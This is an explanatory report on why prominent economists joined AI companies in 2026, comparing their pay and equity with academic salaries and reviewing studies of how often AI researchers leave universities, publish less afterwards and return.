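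Academic pay surveys usually report salaries for nine months. If the American Economic Association's averages do too, the full-year equivalent is about $220,000 for an assistant professor, still well below OpenAI's minimum, and about $350,000 for a full professor, almost exactly the middle of Anthropic's range. Few professors find paid work for the whole summer, so most don't earn the full-year amount. But for a senior economist, the advertised base salary may not be much higher than the university's.

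The four economists probably already earned more than the average. Jones teaches at Stanford's business school, and Imas and Chatterji also came from business schools, which generally pay more than economics departments. All four were prominent enough to have had offers from rival universities, and matching such an offer is one of the main ways a professor gets a raise.

Universities often let professors consult for about a day a week, and economists can earn a lot by advising companies or testifying in competition cases. Salary surveys don't include this income. Akcigit and colleagues measured part of it for AI researchers at universities, who got 7.6% of their earnings from second jobs in industry between 2017 and 2021, up from 6.3% before. For researchers in general, the share stayed at about 5%. These figures are too low because they count wages but leave out most consulting fees.

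A famous economics professor who moved to an AI lab on an advertised base salary and had to stop consulting might therefore have taken a pay cut, not counting equity.

### A hypothetical move

Suppose an economics professor earns $263,000 at a university, takes two years of unpaid leave and joins an AI company. The company offers a base salary of $350,000 and 24,000 shares, of which the professor earns 6,000 a year for four years. The example is invented, but the base salary is close to the middle of Anthropic's advertised range.

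The offer's value depends on the share price, which is also invented. The table shows that value before tax at $83 a share and at half that price.

| | At $83 a share | At $41.50 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Base salary for one year | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| 6,000 shares | $498,000 | $249,000 |
| Total compensation for one year | $848,000 | $599,000 |
| Compared with the university salary | 3.2 times | 2.3 times |
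| Total over two years of leave | $1,696,000 | $1,198,000 |

At $83 each, the shares are worth more than the salary, as they would be at any price above about $58. The professor's total compensation for the year is about the same as the median salary for the president of a private doctoral university, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) puts at $850,000. On the base salary alone, the professor would have earned only a third more than before.

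The grant vests over four years but the leave lasts two, so a professor who goes back to the university on time gives up the remaining 12,000 shares, worth almost $1 million at the higher price. Many companies also give no shares to people who leave within the first year.

Tiku mentions stock options, which are riskier than shares. An option gives an employee the right to buy a share at a price set in advance. If the professor had received 24,000 options with a fixed price of $50 instead of the shares, each year's 6,000 options would be worth $198,000 if the share price were $83, and nothing if it were $41.50, unless the price recovered later.

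The grant in this example is a guess, because nobody has published the size of an economist's grant at an AI lab. It may be too small. Shibu cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's employees receive an average of $1.5 million a year in stock awards, three times what the invented professor gets at $83. But that average covers all employees, and a few very large awards to AI researchers could raise it far above what an economist receives.

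The timing of a share grant can matter more than its size. If the company had granted the shares earlier, when it valued them at $20 each, and the price then rose to $83, they would have more than quadrupled in value. An economist could make a lot of money this way without an unusually high salary, and would also have a financial stake in the company's success while studying its effects on other people.

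### AI researchers

AI researchers' base pay is not much higher than economists'. Anthropic's *Senior Research Scientist, Reward Models* job offers $340,000 to $425,000, and the midpoint of that range is about 9% above the midpoint for Anthropic's economists in spring 2026. The top is higher at OpenAI, where Shibu reports visa filings for research scientists with salaries from $245,000 to $685,000, also excluding bonuses and stock.

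The best evidence on what AI researchers actually earn comes from Akcigit and colleagues, who linked publication records to US employment records. The top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned at least $595,000 in 2001 and at least $1.94 million in 2021. In universities, the same threshold rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap between the two thresholds grew about fivefold, from $294,000 to $1.5 million. These amounts are in 2015 dollars, and $1.94 million would be more than $2.5 million at 2026 prices.

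These thresholds are the lowest pay in the top 1%, so the average pay of that group must be higher. The study covers about 22,500 AI researchers in industry in its most recent period, so only a couple of hundred people earned more than that period's threshold.

The typical researcher earned far less. Between 2011 and 2021, men doing AI research in industry earned an average of $158,000 and women $113,000, compared with $93,000 and $77,000 in universities. These averages, from Akcigit and colleagues, give less weight to very high earners. The university averages also include doctoral students and part-time teachers, which lowers them.

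"Industry" here means any employer that isn't a university, so a hospital counts as well as Google. The researchers publish mostly in fields such as machine learning and computer vision, so an economist who writes about AI's effect on wages would not normally be among them.

Akcigit and colleagues also ran an event study that tracked the earnings of AI researchers before and after they changed jobs, comparing those who left universities for industry with those who moved to another university. Those who went to industry gained about 34% relative to the others in the year of the move, and 63% by the third year afterwards. The gap may have widened because they gradually received their shares, though promotions would have the same effect. Among scientists of all kinds, the gain by the third year was 23%.

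That 63% is a poor guide to how much a star professor's pay rises. The people who went to industry had been earning about 37% less before they moved than those who switched universities. Many were probably young researchers in low-paid jobs, who had more room for a raise than a full professor of economics at Stanford.

The study counts shares that employees have fully earned and options they have exercised, but not options they still hold or any rise in the value of shares they have kept. A researcher who joined a startup in 2018 and held on to the options could have become very rich without the gain appearing in the data. The data end in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released.

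Since then, pay at the top of this market has risen a lot. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed that description, but later press reports of packages worth nine figures over several years made the general scale believable. Only a few people with rare experience of training the largest models got such offers, and Meta wanted them to build a product on which it was spending tens of billions of dollars. An economist hired to study the labour market does quite different work, and there is no reason to expect similar pay.

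### Mathematics graduates

*The Million-Dollar Talent Wars for 20-Something Math Geniuses* (Amann, 2026) reported that new graduates and PhDs were getting million-dollar pay deals. The Wall Street Journal published it on 30 July, a day after a reprint of Tiku's article appeared online, and a reader of both stories could easily have confused the two.

The firms paying the million dollars are elite trading firms, which use mathematical models to decide what to buy and sell. AI labs compete with them for the same few graduates. The trading firms can afford to pay this much because a single employee's algorithm can bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. One of them, Jane Street, made a record profit of $10.3 billion in the first three months of 2026.

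Amann's evidence that pay has risen comes from Matt Stabile, who runs a recruitment firm in New York. Stabile says early-career packages close to a million dollars were rare a few years ago and now surprise nobody. Recruiters see a lot of offers, but they also benefit when employers believe everyone else is paying more.

Nor do these offers reveal much about Tsimerman, the prizewinning professor who joined OpenAI, and Tiku gives no figure for that job either.

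### How far "record" holds up

Pay for the top AI researchers can fairly be called a record, though pay for most AI researchers cannot. Employment data show that pay at the top more than tripled in twenty years after inflation, and Meta's offers in 2025 went far beyond anything in those data. Pay for mathematics graduates is probably a record too, but the evidence is a recruiter's word, and the money comes largely from finance.

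Nobody has shown that economists' pay has set a record. That would require knowing what at least one of the four earns, including equity, and what the best-paid economists earned before, and neither figure is public. The adverts show that the two AI labs pay young economists much more than universities do, and that Anthropic's offers rose quickly in about a year, but they don't go back far enough to establish a record.

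Other employers already pay similar amounts. America by Numbers lists two economist filings each for Texas and Florida in 2026, and its medians and averages imply that the higher salary in each state was $325,000, nearly the midpoint of OpenAI's range. Economists who run investment funds or consulting firms can earn much more, and they don't have to advertise their pay.

Another candidate for the record is Hal Varian, who started consulting for Google two years before the company first sold shares to the public. If Google paid him partly in shares then, and he kept them, he has made far more from the work than the recruits of 2026 have so far.

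## Why do companies want professors, and why do professors accept?

An AI company can advertise for a young economist to analyse its usage data, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do. That work doesn't require a famous professor from Chicago or Stanford, so the companies presumably want something more from their well-known recruits. They have only partly explained in public what that is.

### What the companies say

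Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all explain the hiring in much the same way. They say that people need better information about AI's effect on the economy, and that the companies can provide it. Michael Appel, a Google spokesperson, told Tiku that decision makers need more research and data to respond to events as they happen. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who runs the Anthropic Institute, said on the podcast Odd Lots in May 2026 that the company's research helps "produce better data for the world", even when the findings reflect badly on AI. Chatterji of OpenAI wrote in July that publishing quickly helps policymakers and business leaders act "while the window for making decisions is still open".

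Molly Kinder, a former Brookings Institution researcher who now runs an organisation focused on AI's effect on workers, says lawmakers are hesitating to act because they lack data on jobs, while economists' predictions are "all over the map". She is confident that the new recruits will press Google and Anthropic to release more data. If she is right, the professors could be useful to lawmakers whatever the companies' reasons for hiring them.

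The companies also say they want to help the world prepare, and the best evidence for this is the recruits' work. In September 2026 Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum for their own and outside researchers (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). One of its first essays, *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), assesses eleven policies for managing the disruption that advanced AI may cause. It considers each policy's feasibility, its effects on people's welfare and on democracy, and whether it would hold up in different economic futures. Governments need this kind of work, but a company that may face regulation also has an interest in which policies people discuss.

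Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, has a different complaint. Mishkin told Tiku that AI companies sometimes concentrate on a future "where every worker gets automated one day" and so pay less attention to other effects, such as jobs getting worse or employers taking AI as permission to restructure. Even a good essay about policy for AGI is open to that objection.

The companies mention political pressure less than any other motive. On the same day in July, the Pew Research Center reported that 49% of Americans were "very concerned" about AI's role in the economy, and Google published its finding that AI was helping workers. That month, Anthropic began an advertising campaign with a commercial that opens on a burning house while a voice asks what it would mean to work if AI took almost all the jobs.

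Google hired Imas before these events, so they can't explain that decision. But people were already worried about AI before the poll, and a company that pays for commercials about that fear is plainly trying to address it.

### The value of a known name

Critics suspect that the companies are mainly buying a reputation. Tiku writes that an academic who joins a company keeps "some of the authority of an outside expert". When Google announces that AI is good for workers, many people will assume it is marketing, but they may take the claim more seriously if it comes from a professor who was respected before Google paid them.

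A company that wants a famous economist who takes advanced AI seriously has few to choose from. Kinder says there is no "endless bench" of experts who both understand the technology and have the public's trust. The Economist's *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* (2026) reported that most academic economists seemed "oddly uninterested" in studying AI's impact, and that the centre of the field was moving out of universities.

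A company job may add to a professor's authority in Washington. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor who has vowed never to work for a big technology company, heard from a friend on Capitol Hill that lawmakers prefer to talk to experts with some tie to industry. This is a secondhand impression, so it isn't strong evidence. If it is true, the professor and the company both benefit from being associated with each other.

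Anthropic probably wanted Korinek's work as well as his reputation, which is evidence that reputation is not all the companies want. Hendrick (2025) reported in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council* that Korinek was one of ten people on a new council advising Anthropic on economics. Korinek described the role as guiding research and commenting on the company's assessments of its economic impact. Anthropic could therefore point to his involvement for about a year before hiring him, and an outside adviser sounds more independent than an employee. By hiring him, the company gave up some of that appearance of independence and got far more of his time.

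The same seems true of Google. Imas wrote on Substack about joining DeepMind "to develop a research program on the economics of AGI", and soon described the output of "our group". Someone has to choose the group's questions and recruit good people, and an established professor has practice at both.

### Why the professors accept

Tiku lists several attractions: data that outsiders can't get, enormous computing resources, work on a problem that many consider the most urgent in the world, and better pay. But the article doesn't quote Jones, Korinek or Imas on why they accepted. Elsewhere, Korinek and Imas have talked about the research, as expected, since few people mention company shares when they announce a new job.

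Imas's first big project at DeepMind gives some idea of what the job adds. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) ask why the economy has changed so little while AI agents have improved so fast. They argue that a single agent's skill is the wrong thing to measure, because firms compete as organisations. They distinguish competence (skill at tasks such as coding) from coordination (how well agents work together). Past a certain level of coordination, they argue, firms could grow much larger than they can today. They also expect AI to affect wages before it affects employment.

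As Imas describes it, this work is mostly theory, and a professor could have done it in Chicago. But few economists outside DeepMind could count on a co-author like Shane Legg, one of its co-founders. An economist inside a lab can probably also see new models before the public does, which helps in predicting their effects. Computing power probably matters less to an economist.

Korinek says he is concerned that there isn't much time. He studied financial crises before turning to AI in 2015, when he was watching the technology improve and had just become a father, according to Cole. His latest paper finds that fully automating AI research could set off an explosion in economic growth in as little as three years. An economist who believes that will find academic publishing very slow, since a paper can take years to appear.

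Urgency alone doesn't explain why Korinek joined Anthropic. In a conversation transcribed in The Singju Post's *The $100 Trillion Question*, he said the time had come for government institutions to acquire expertise in AI and in dealing with AI companies. By itself, that is an argument for joining a government. He has also testified to the US Senate on preparing workers for AI, so he had some influence on policy before he joined the company.

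Like-minded colleagues may have mattered too. At Virginia, Korinek joined an interdisciplinary group on human and machine intelligence, which he told Cole gave him an intellectual community beyond economics. If most academic economists are as uninterested in AI as The Economist says, an economist who studies AI could easily feel more at home in an AI lab than in an economics department.

Clark made a similar choice ten years earlier, though as a journalist. In The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, Joe Weisenthal, a former colleague at Bloomberg, reads out a message Clark sent when he left in 2016. Clark wrote that "AI is more important than anything else".

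### Lower pay for better work

Economists call the difference in pay that makes up for a job's good or bad features a compensating wage differential. Employers usually have to pay extra for dangerous or unpleasant work, and people will accept less for work they enjoy. If an economist turns down $250,000 a year at a bank for $200,000 at a university because the university lets professors choose their own research, that freedom is worth at least $50,000 a year to the economist.

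Such differentials are hard to measure because the most able people tend to get jobs that are better in every way. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, got around this by comparing several offers made to the same person.

Suppose an able biologist can earn $80,000 at a firm that forbids publishing or $60,000 at one that allows it, while a less able biologist can earn $60,000 without publishing or $45,000 with it. Each would give up a quarter of their pay to publish. But if the abler biologist takes the job that allows publishing and the other takes the job that forbids it, both earn $60,000, and anyone comparing their salaries would conclude that scientists give up no pay to publish.

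In 1998 and 1999, Stern surveyed biologists with PhDs who were looking for permanent research jobs. Most had been in temporary research posts. Together, 107 of them reported 223 job offers. Stern excluded people with only one offer and jobs that didn't involve research, which left 66 biologists with 166 offers from companies, universities, hospitals and government laboratories. The salary analysis used the 123 offers with enough detail.

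Across all the offers, jobs that allowed publishing paid almost the same as jobs that didn't. But among offers to the same person, jobs that allowed it paid about 25% less, or roughly $15,000 a year on an average salary of just over $60,000. Jobs that let biologists continue their earlier research also paid less, although that result weakened once Stern accounted for the type of employer. Similarly, only 16 of the 53 biologists who ranked their offers put the best-paid job first for freedom to choose projects.

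The 25% estimate is uncertain because more than nine in ten of the offers allowed publishing, so it depends on perhaps a dozen that did not. When Stern left out the academic jobs, the discount shrank and the evidence for it weakened. The study also looked at biologists near the start of their careers, not tenured economics professors. It is good evidence that some researchers will give up a lot of money to publish, but the exact percentage shouldn't be applied to anyone at Anthropic or Google.

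### When the pay is better too

AI companies seem to offer economists better pay and, in some ways, better conditions for research. Stern's theory allows for this, because a firm whose scientists publish may learn of new discoveries sooner, earn more as a result, and share some of the gain with them. An AI company could also gain if an economist's published work wins the trust of lawmakers, and it might be willing to pay for that.

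The money may also make up for drawbacks. A professor who joins a company has less freedom to choose topics, may not be able to publish everything, and risks losing the trust of some colleagues. Taking leave instead of resigning avoids another large drawback, the loss of tenure. Companies may also have had to outbid each other because so few suitable economists were available.

The jobs offered both data and shares, so it is hard to tell why anyone accepted. An economist who cared about only one of these would still have taken the job. Motives are easier to infer when people gave something up, such as a professor who chose an AI lab over a trading firm that paid more, or the economists who turned the labs down.

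If a few dozen economists disclosed the pay and publishing terms of every offer they had received, researchers could use Stern's method to estimate how much those economists value the freedom to publish. They could also see whether companies that restrict publishing have to pay more.

### Could AI do the economists' work?

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, thinks AI can already do much of what economic advisers' staff used to do. In October 2026 he told Irwin (*AI economic research is getting really good*, 2026) that if he had to choose between 20 staff and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI. He had just launched Econvitals, a website of economic data and analysis that he built in his spare time with some research assistants and a lot of help from Claude. Irwin thought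 such a site would once have taken thousands of hours of work and a seven-figure budget.

In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) believes that ten people with AI could now do most of the work that about 35 people did when he ran the Council of Economic Advisers. About ten of the 35 were senior economists, many of them professors on leave. His own first job there, as a junior economist under President Clinton, was mostly writing short analyses, memos and drafts. He thinks AI directed by senior people could do 95% of that job.

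Furman's argument is mainly about the tasks economists do, not how clever they are. A junior economist mostly writes things on a computer and emails them to someone, which AI can do. The chair spends the day in meetings, briefing the president, testifying to Congress and talking to other economists. Furman groups some senior economists with decades of experience with the juniors because they do the same kind of work.

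Many of Furman's former colleagues disagreed. Irwin (2026) collected their replies in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the CEA under President Biden, said that advisers have to fit their analysis to a president's plans for the day, and that AI is bad at reading a room. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who once worked for Furman, pointed out that his staff had gone on to run important institutions. Without junior jobs, it isn't clear where the next senior economists would come from.

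Casey Mulligan, who served on the Council of Economic Advisers in President Trump's first term, built AI tools at two federal offices. The offices ended up needing more economists, because the research got quicker and better and people asked for more of it.

Sahm later made a different objection, which 凤凰网's *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026) summarises in Chinese. Sahm thinks the CEA's most important job is to stop bad ideas, which AI models often fail to point out. The economist Kenneth Arrow used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was write a memo against widening the Panama Canal with atomic bombs, when he was a CEA economist in the 1960s. Sahm argues that staff on leave from universities have less to lose by saying no than political appointees do, and in her experience they say it more often.

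The argument applies fairly well to AI companies, though none of these people was talking about them. If Furman is right, the companies should soon need fewer economists to clean data and write first drafts, but they would still want someone to choose the questions and defend the answers before a Senate committee. Anna Wong, chief US economist at Bloomberg, says that a senior person can now go far with just an idea. That would make a good professor more valuable to a company, because the professor would no longer need a large team.

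The companies' own hiring doesn't fully support this yet. In June and July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still advertising for research economists whose main duty was analysis. These companies have the best AI systems and strong reasons to use them, so it is a little surprising that they wanted more people for this work. Mulligan's experience may explain it. The new recruits may also spend much of their time directing AI, and the adverts appeared before Furman made his claim.

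*Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) divides knowledge work into producing something, checking that it is correct, and judging whether it was what anyone wanted. AI has made producing things much easier. Furman thinks AI can now do the checking too, because he considers a properly built system with fact-checking agents more reliable than any human. That leaves judgement, where he says the best humans are still more creative.

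Credibility may matter as much to these companies as judgement, though it isn't on Goldsmith-Pinkham's list. A sceptical senator would probably doubt a report written by Claude on whether Claude destroys jobs, even if every number in it were right. Furman says anyone could now produce 300 competent papers a year. When competent papers are that easy to produce, readers have more reason to care who is willing to sign one.

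An economist's signature on a paper is worth most if the economist would refuse to sign a bad one. Professors on leave at Anthropic or Google have a university to return to, like the CEA staff Sahm describes, which makes it easier to refuse. But the CEA doesn't give its economists shares, and a professor who leaves a company early after a disagreement could lose a fortune in unvested shares.

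## How many academics leave, do they return, and what do they publish afterwards?

The economists who joined AI companies in 2026 left too recently to show how such a move affects a career. The best evidence comes from Akcigit and colleagues, who followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from job to job between 2001 and 2021, including those who stopped publishing. Few were economists, so the findings may not apply to someone like Jones or Imas.

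### Matching papers to jobs

Studies of academic careers often rely on the employer that authors list on their papers, so professors who join a company and stop publishing disappear from the data. Akcigit and colleagues instead looked up the authors in US employment records, which the Census Bureau gets from the states' unemployment insurance systems.

A paper gives an author's name and university but no date of birth, so the matching takes several steps. Suppose a Maria Lopez at a university in Ohio published a paper on image recognition in 2012. The researchers search government records for people with that name who live within 50 miles of the university, and find three. They also look up the university in the Census Bureau's register of employers, then check which of the three worked there within two years of the paper. If only one did, they can follow her jobs and pay from 2001 to 2021,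 even if she never publishes again.

This worked for 63% of paper-author pairs. It fails for many people who live far from their university. Mistakes are also more likely because 16% of authors in the database have a one-letter first or last name. Unemployment insurance doesn't cover some PhD stipends. Researchers who leave the country also disappear from the records, so a move from Stanford to Google DeepMind's London office would not count as a move to industry.

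Akcigit and colleagues count people as AI researchers if they publish mostly in one of seven fields, including machine learning, computer vision and data science. They count people as academics if their best-paid job is at a university, college or business school. This includes PhD students on the payroll, so a student who finishes a doctorate and joins Google counts as an academic who left. So do a professor on unpaid leave and one who still teaches part-time but earns more from a company. All four economists have left academia by this rule.

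A larger group of academics works for companies on the side. Between 2017 and 2021, 11.5% of academic AI researchers also had a job outside universities, not counting most consulting, up from 9.9% between 2001 and 2016.

### How many leave

By 2019, 68% of the AI researchers in the data worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. The number in academia roughly tripled over the two decades, from 3,800 to 12,000, but the number in industry grew faster, from 3,500 to 22,500.

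The figures probably exaggerate the shift. The employment records start in 2001, and researchers are matched to them only if they had a job within two years of publishing a paper. An engineer who published one paper as a student in 1985 and then spent a career at IBM is therefore missing, while someone who did the same in 2003 stays in the count until 2021. As a result, former academics accumulate in the data over time in every field. By the same counts, industry's share rose from 43% to 58% among all scientists, so AI, where it rose from 48% to 65%, looks less unusual than the headline figure suggests.

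The transition rate is a better guide. It is the share of university researchers who move to a job outside universities in a year, so people who left long ago don't affect it.

| AI researchers at US universities | Start of the data | 2010 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 1.4% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| Under 40 | 3.1% | 4.4% | 6.6% |
| 40 and over | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The data cover about 12,000 academic AI researchers, so 3.4% is roughly 400 people a year. Many of them were probably finishing a PhD or a temporary research post and would have needed a new job anyway.

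Established professors are mostly over 40, and only about one in ninety AI researchers of that age left in 2021. At that rate, a university with 50 AI researchers over 40 would lose one about every two years. Among those who left, researchers over 45 were much less likely than younger ones to join information businesses, and more of them went into health care.

Young researchers increasingly went to large, established firms, which Akcigit and colleagues define as at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. After 2017 the yearly rate of moves to such firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for all other firms stayed at 2.6%. They connect this with the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, which Google researchers published in 2017 and which works best with large amounts of data and computing power. They may well be right, but some of the rise could be due to Google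 reaching the 20-year threshold in 2018. OpenAI and Anthropic are still too young to count as established.

Much of the competition is for people who have never had a permanent university post. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) matched about 150,000 people who had published computer science papers to their online career profiles. Of those who finished a PhD in 2005, about 26% had a tenure-track job (one that can lead to a permanent post) three years later, and 5% worked for one of six big technology firms. For those who finished in 2020, the figures were 15% and 11%.

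Publishing good papers helps people get these company jobs. ICLR, a leading AI conference, publishes reviewers' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Near the cut-off, acceptance is partly luck. In 2014, a rival conference had two groups of editors handle some of the same papers, and 60% of those accepted by one group were rejected by the other. Miserocchi and colleagues compared first-time authors whose papers got into ICLR with similar authors whose papers had similar scores but did not get in. Acceptance made people about 3 percentage points more likely to be working for a top firm a year later, and 4.5 to 6.7 points more likely in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and temporary researchers, and about 2 points for people who already had other academic jobs.

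*Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security that first ran in Nature, gives the most dramatic figure on who leaves. It says that AI researchers who were about five years into their careers and among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The figure comes from a statistical model based on nearly seven million papers. It compares two extremes without giving the chance of leaving for either, so it can't be used to work out how many people leave. An average ten-year veteran probably had almost no chance of leaving in a given year, so even 100 times that chance could be modest.

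### Fewer papers, more patents

Akcigit and colleagues used the same event study for papers and patents as for earnings, covering moves between 2004 and 2018. They compared academics who left for industry with academics who changed universities, which removes some of the difference between people who change jobs and people who stay. They left out the year just before the move, when someone may have been busy looking for a job, and measured changes from the year before that.

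For the number of papers, their equation amounts to a multiplication:

papers in a year = the person's usual output × what is normal for that field, age and year × the effect of having moved to industry

They estimate the last term separately for each year, from three years before the move to three years after.

Suppose ten people who will join companies write 20 papers a year between them, and ten who will change universities write 40. Three years after the moves, the university group writes 46 a year, or 15% more. If the company group's output had grown at the same rate, it would write 23. It writes 8, which is 65% fewer than expected. The groups' different starting levels don't affect the result because the comparison is between their rates of change.

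After three years, movers wrote an estimated 65% fewer papers than expected, while their patents increased by about 530%. The coefficients are logarithms, so the −1.04 for papers converts to exp(−1.04) = 0.35 times the expected number, and the 1.84 for patents converts to exp(1.84) = 6.3 times. The table converts the coefficients for each year.

| Time since the move | Papers a year | Patents a year |
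|---|---|---|
| Year of the move | −25% | +242% |
| One year | −49% | +1,233% |
| Two years | −59% | +639% |
| Three years | −65% | +530% |

The number of papers falls steadily, probably because people who move still have university work waiting to be published. After three years, the estimated drop is between about 57% and 71%, allowing for the margin of error.

The patent figures vary widely because these researchers started with very few patents. Before moving, they averaged about two papers and 0.06 patents a year. Afterwards, if the comparison group's output had stayed level, they would have averaged about 0.75 papers and 0.4 patents a year, a loss of more than one paper and a gain of about a third of a patent. The 530% increase in patenting is also very imprecise, with a margin of error running from about double the old rate to about 18 times it.

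Many people stopped publishing after they moved to companies. About 65% of those whom companies later hired had published at least one paper in the baseline year, and the move lowered the chance of publishing by 30 percentage points. That is a fall of nearly half relative to the 65% baseline, although Akcigit and colleagues call it a third.

Differences in people's usual output cancel out, so they can't explain the result. Field, age and calendar year can't explain it either, because the comparisons are between people who share all three. The two groups' output also moved in parallel before the job changes, so the company recruits weren't already falling behind.

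The comparison can't account for a change in a researcher's plans that happens just before the move and doesn't show up in the earlier years. A researcher who gets tired of writing papers and wants to build products might choose a company for that reason, and would have published less at a university too. The same goes for someone who expects to be denied tenure. The comparison group may also have had unusual reasons to publish, because universities generally expect papers from people they have just hired. Some of the 65% could therefore come from differences in who leaves, or from the pressure on the comparison group to publish.

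Miserocchi and colleagues found something similar with different data. They compared people who moved to the six big technology firms with people who moved into tenure-track jobs. Five years later, those at the firms were publishing about 57% less relative to the tenure-track group, with AI papers down 46% and other computer science papers down 65%. But tenure-track jobs put people under great pressure to publish, and the output of those who joined the firms had been rising faster before they moved, especially in AI. Some may have been writing more in the hope of being hired, which would exaggerate the later fall. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that without the moves, about 1,050 more AI papers and 1,978 more other computer science papers would be published each year, but warn that factors like these could make the true loss larger or smaller.

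The studies disagree about how productive the leavers were at the start. In Akcigit and colleagues' data, leavers wrote about 38% fewer papers than academics who changed universities. In Miserocchi and colleagues' data, leavers wrote more than those who took tenure-track jobs. The results probably differ because Akcigit and colleagues include every employer outside universities, while Miserocchi and colleagues study Google and Meta, which can be choosier than most. An AI lab hiring today is more like Google than like the average employer outside universities.

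Technology companies were also more relaxed about publishing before ChatGPT. The Logic, a Canadian news site, reports that US firms hired university researchers in the mid-2010s and let them keep sharing their work, but began to reconsider after ChatGPT's release. Richard Socher, who runs the AI company You.com, remembers a time when "everyone was publishing, in all the major labs, all the time". Output fell by 65% for people who moved between 2004 and 2018, so the fall could easily be steeper for someone who joins an AI lab to build models now.

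### Novelty and citations

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues found in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) that researchers who moved to industry got more citations at first, but the gain didn't last. In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), Jurowetzki, Hain and new co-authors used OpenAlex, a large open database of scholarly work, and found that movers' research tended to become less novel and have less impact after the switch.

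Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who moved to the top firms became about 10 percentage points less likely to produce any work that others cited. But they became relatively more likely to produce AI papers that ranked in the top tenth for citations over three years. They became less likely to produce highly cited papers outside AI.

These results may conflict less than they seem to. A company that releases only its most impressive work will publish fewer papers and still have some big successes. A paper can also get thousands of citations without being very original, for example by making a popular method work better. Miserocchi and colleagues mention earlier research on AI that found academic teams were more likely to do novel work and industry teams were more likely to get cited.

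A company's choice of what to publish could also distort the measure of novelty. If it keeps its most original ideas secret because they are valuable, its researchers will look less original in print than they are. Outsiders see only published work, so they can't tell whether researchers had fewer new ideas or stopped sharing them, though either way outsiders have fewer new ideas to use.

### From AI researchers to economists

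The patent results hardly apply to economists, who rarely have anything to patent. An economist at a company is more likely to replace papers with internal memos and product advice, which outsiders can't count.

Whether economists also publish less depends on the job. The older kind of company economist designed auctions or set prices. The value of that work depended partly on rivals not seeing it, so someone in that job could easily publish 65% less. The professors hired in 2026 joined teams that advertise academic papers as part of the work, and Imas released a long paper and a policy essay within months of joining DeepMind. Their output is likely to fall less, and may not fall at all.

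Counting the economists' papers too soon would be misleading. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, which accept or reject papers within months, and their output still took three years to fall by 65%. Economics journals are much slower. Most of what Jones or Korinek publishes in journals before 2028 will probably be work they began at Stanford or Virginia, so a long list of publications in those years won't show that their companies let them publish freely. Counting the companies' own reports as papers would make the economists look more productive than a university would judge them to be, but leaving the reports out would omit much of what they were hired to write.

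The bigger problem is that the event study excludes short leaves. It includes people who moved to industry only if they spent four years in university jobs before the move and four calendar years outside universities from the year they left. A professor who spends two years at Anthropic and then returns to Stanford would not qualify. The 65% therefore applies to people who left for good, or at least for a long time, and is weak evidence about professors who take two years off.

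Economics is also a much smaller profession. About 4,000 people a year get a PhD in computer science or electrical engineering in the United States, roughly three times as many as in economics. Miserocchi and colleagues note that industry jobs have become more common in both subjects. The US government's Survey of Earned Doctorates records new PhDs' plans, so it is useful for studying first jobs but not for counting the tenured economists who leave in mid-career.

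The Census data could probably answer that question. Akcigit and colleagues linked about 1.7 million researchers in all subjects to their jobs. Analyzing separately those who publish mainly in economics would show how often they leave and return, and would allow an event study. Akcigit and colleagues report earnings for scientists in general who left, but they report effects on papers and patents only for AI researchers. Until someone analyzes economists separately, their 3.4% and 65% can serve only as stand-ins for figures on economists.

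### Coming back

About 70% of the AI researchers who left universities were still in industry within five years. The other 30% include people who returned to universities, and perhaps some who moved abroad or stopped working. The earlier paper by Jurowetzki and colleagues also found a fair number of researchers moving from industry to universities, though more went the other way.

Returns from the largest technology firms look much rarer. In Miserocchi and colleagues' data, about 0.56% of researchers at the six top firms moved to academia each year, compared with 1.7% at other companies. At the top firms' rate, fewer than 3 in 100 would move within five years. This is far below 30% mainly because the two studies covered different groups. Akcigit and colleagues followed people who had just left a university, while Miserocchi and colleagues counted everyone at the firms, including long-serving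 staff and people who had joined straight from their studies.

Researchers who kept publishing were more likely to return to academia. At the top firms, those who published a computer science paper outside AI were about 0.5 percentage points more likely to move to academia the next year, nearly double the usual rate. For an AI paper, the increase was about 0.3 points. Publishing may not be the cause, since anyone who hopes to return has a reason to keep writing papers. But a company that stops its researchers from publishing probably makes it harder for them to return.

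Joey Gonzalez predicted that most computer scientists on leave would stay in industry. 张 reports him as saying that once he had a company's research resources, it would be very hard to go back to working with poorly equipped graduate students. He thinks academia works best when people learn things in industry that they couldn't learn on campus and bring them back to the classroom, but he doubts that this will continue.

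The 70% figure fits his prediction but doesn't test it, because it includes new PhDs who took their first proper job and had no university post to return to. Tenured professors on leave can return without applying, so a higher share of them should go back. But pay and computing power at the AI labs have grown enormously since the data end, which should lower that share. These studies don't show which effect is larger.

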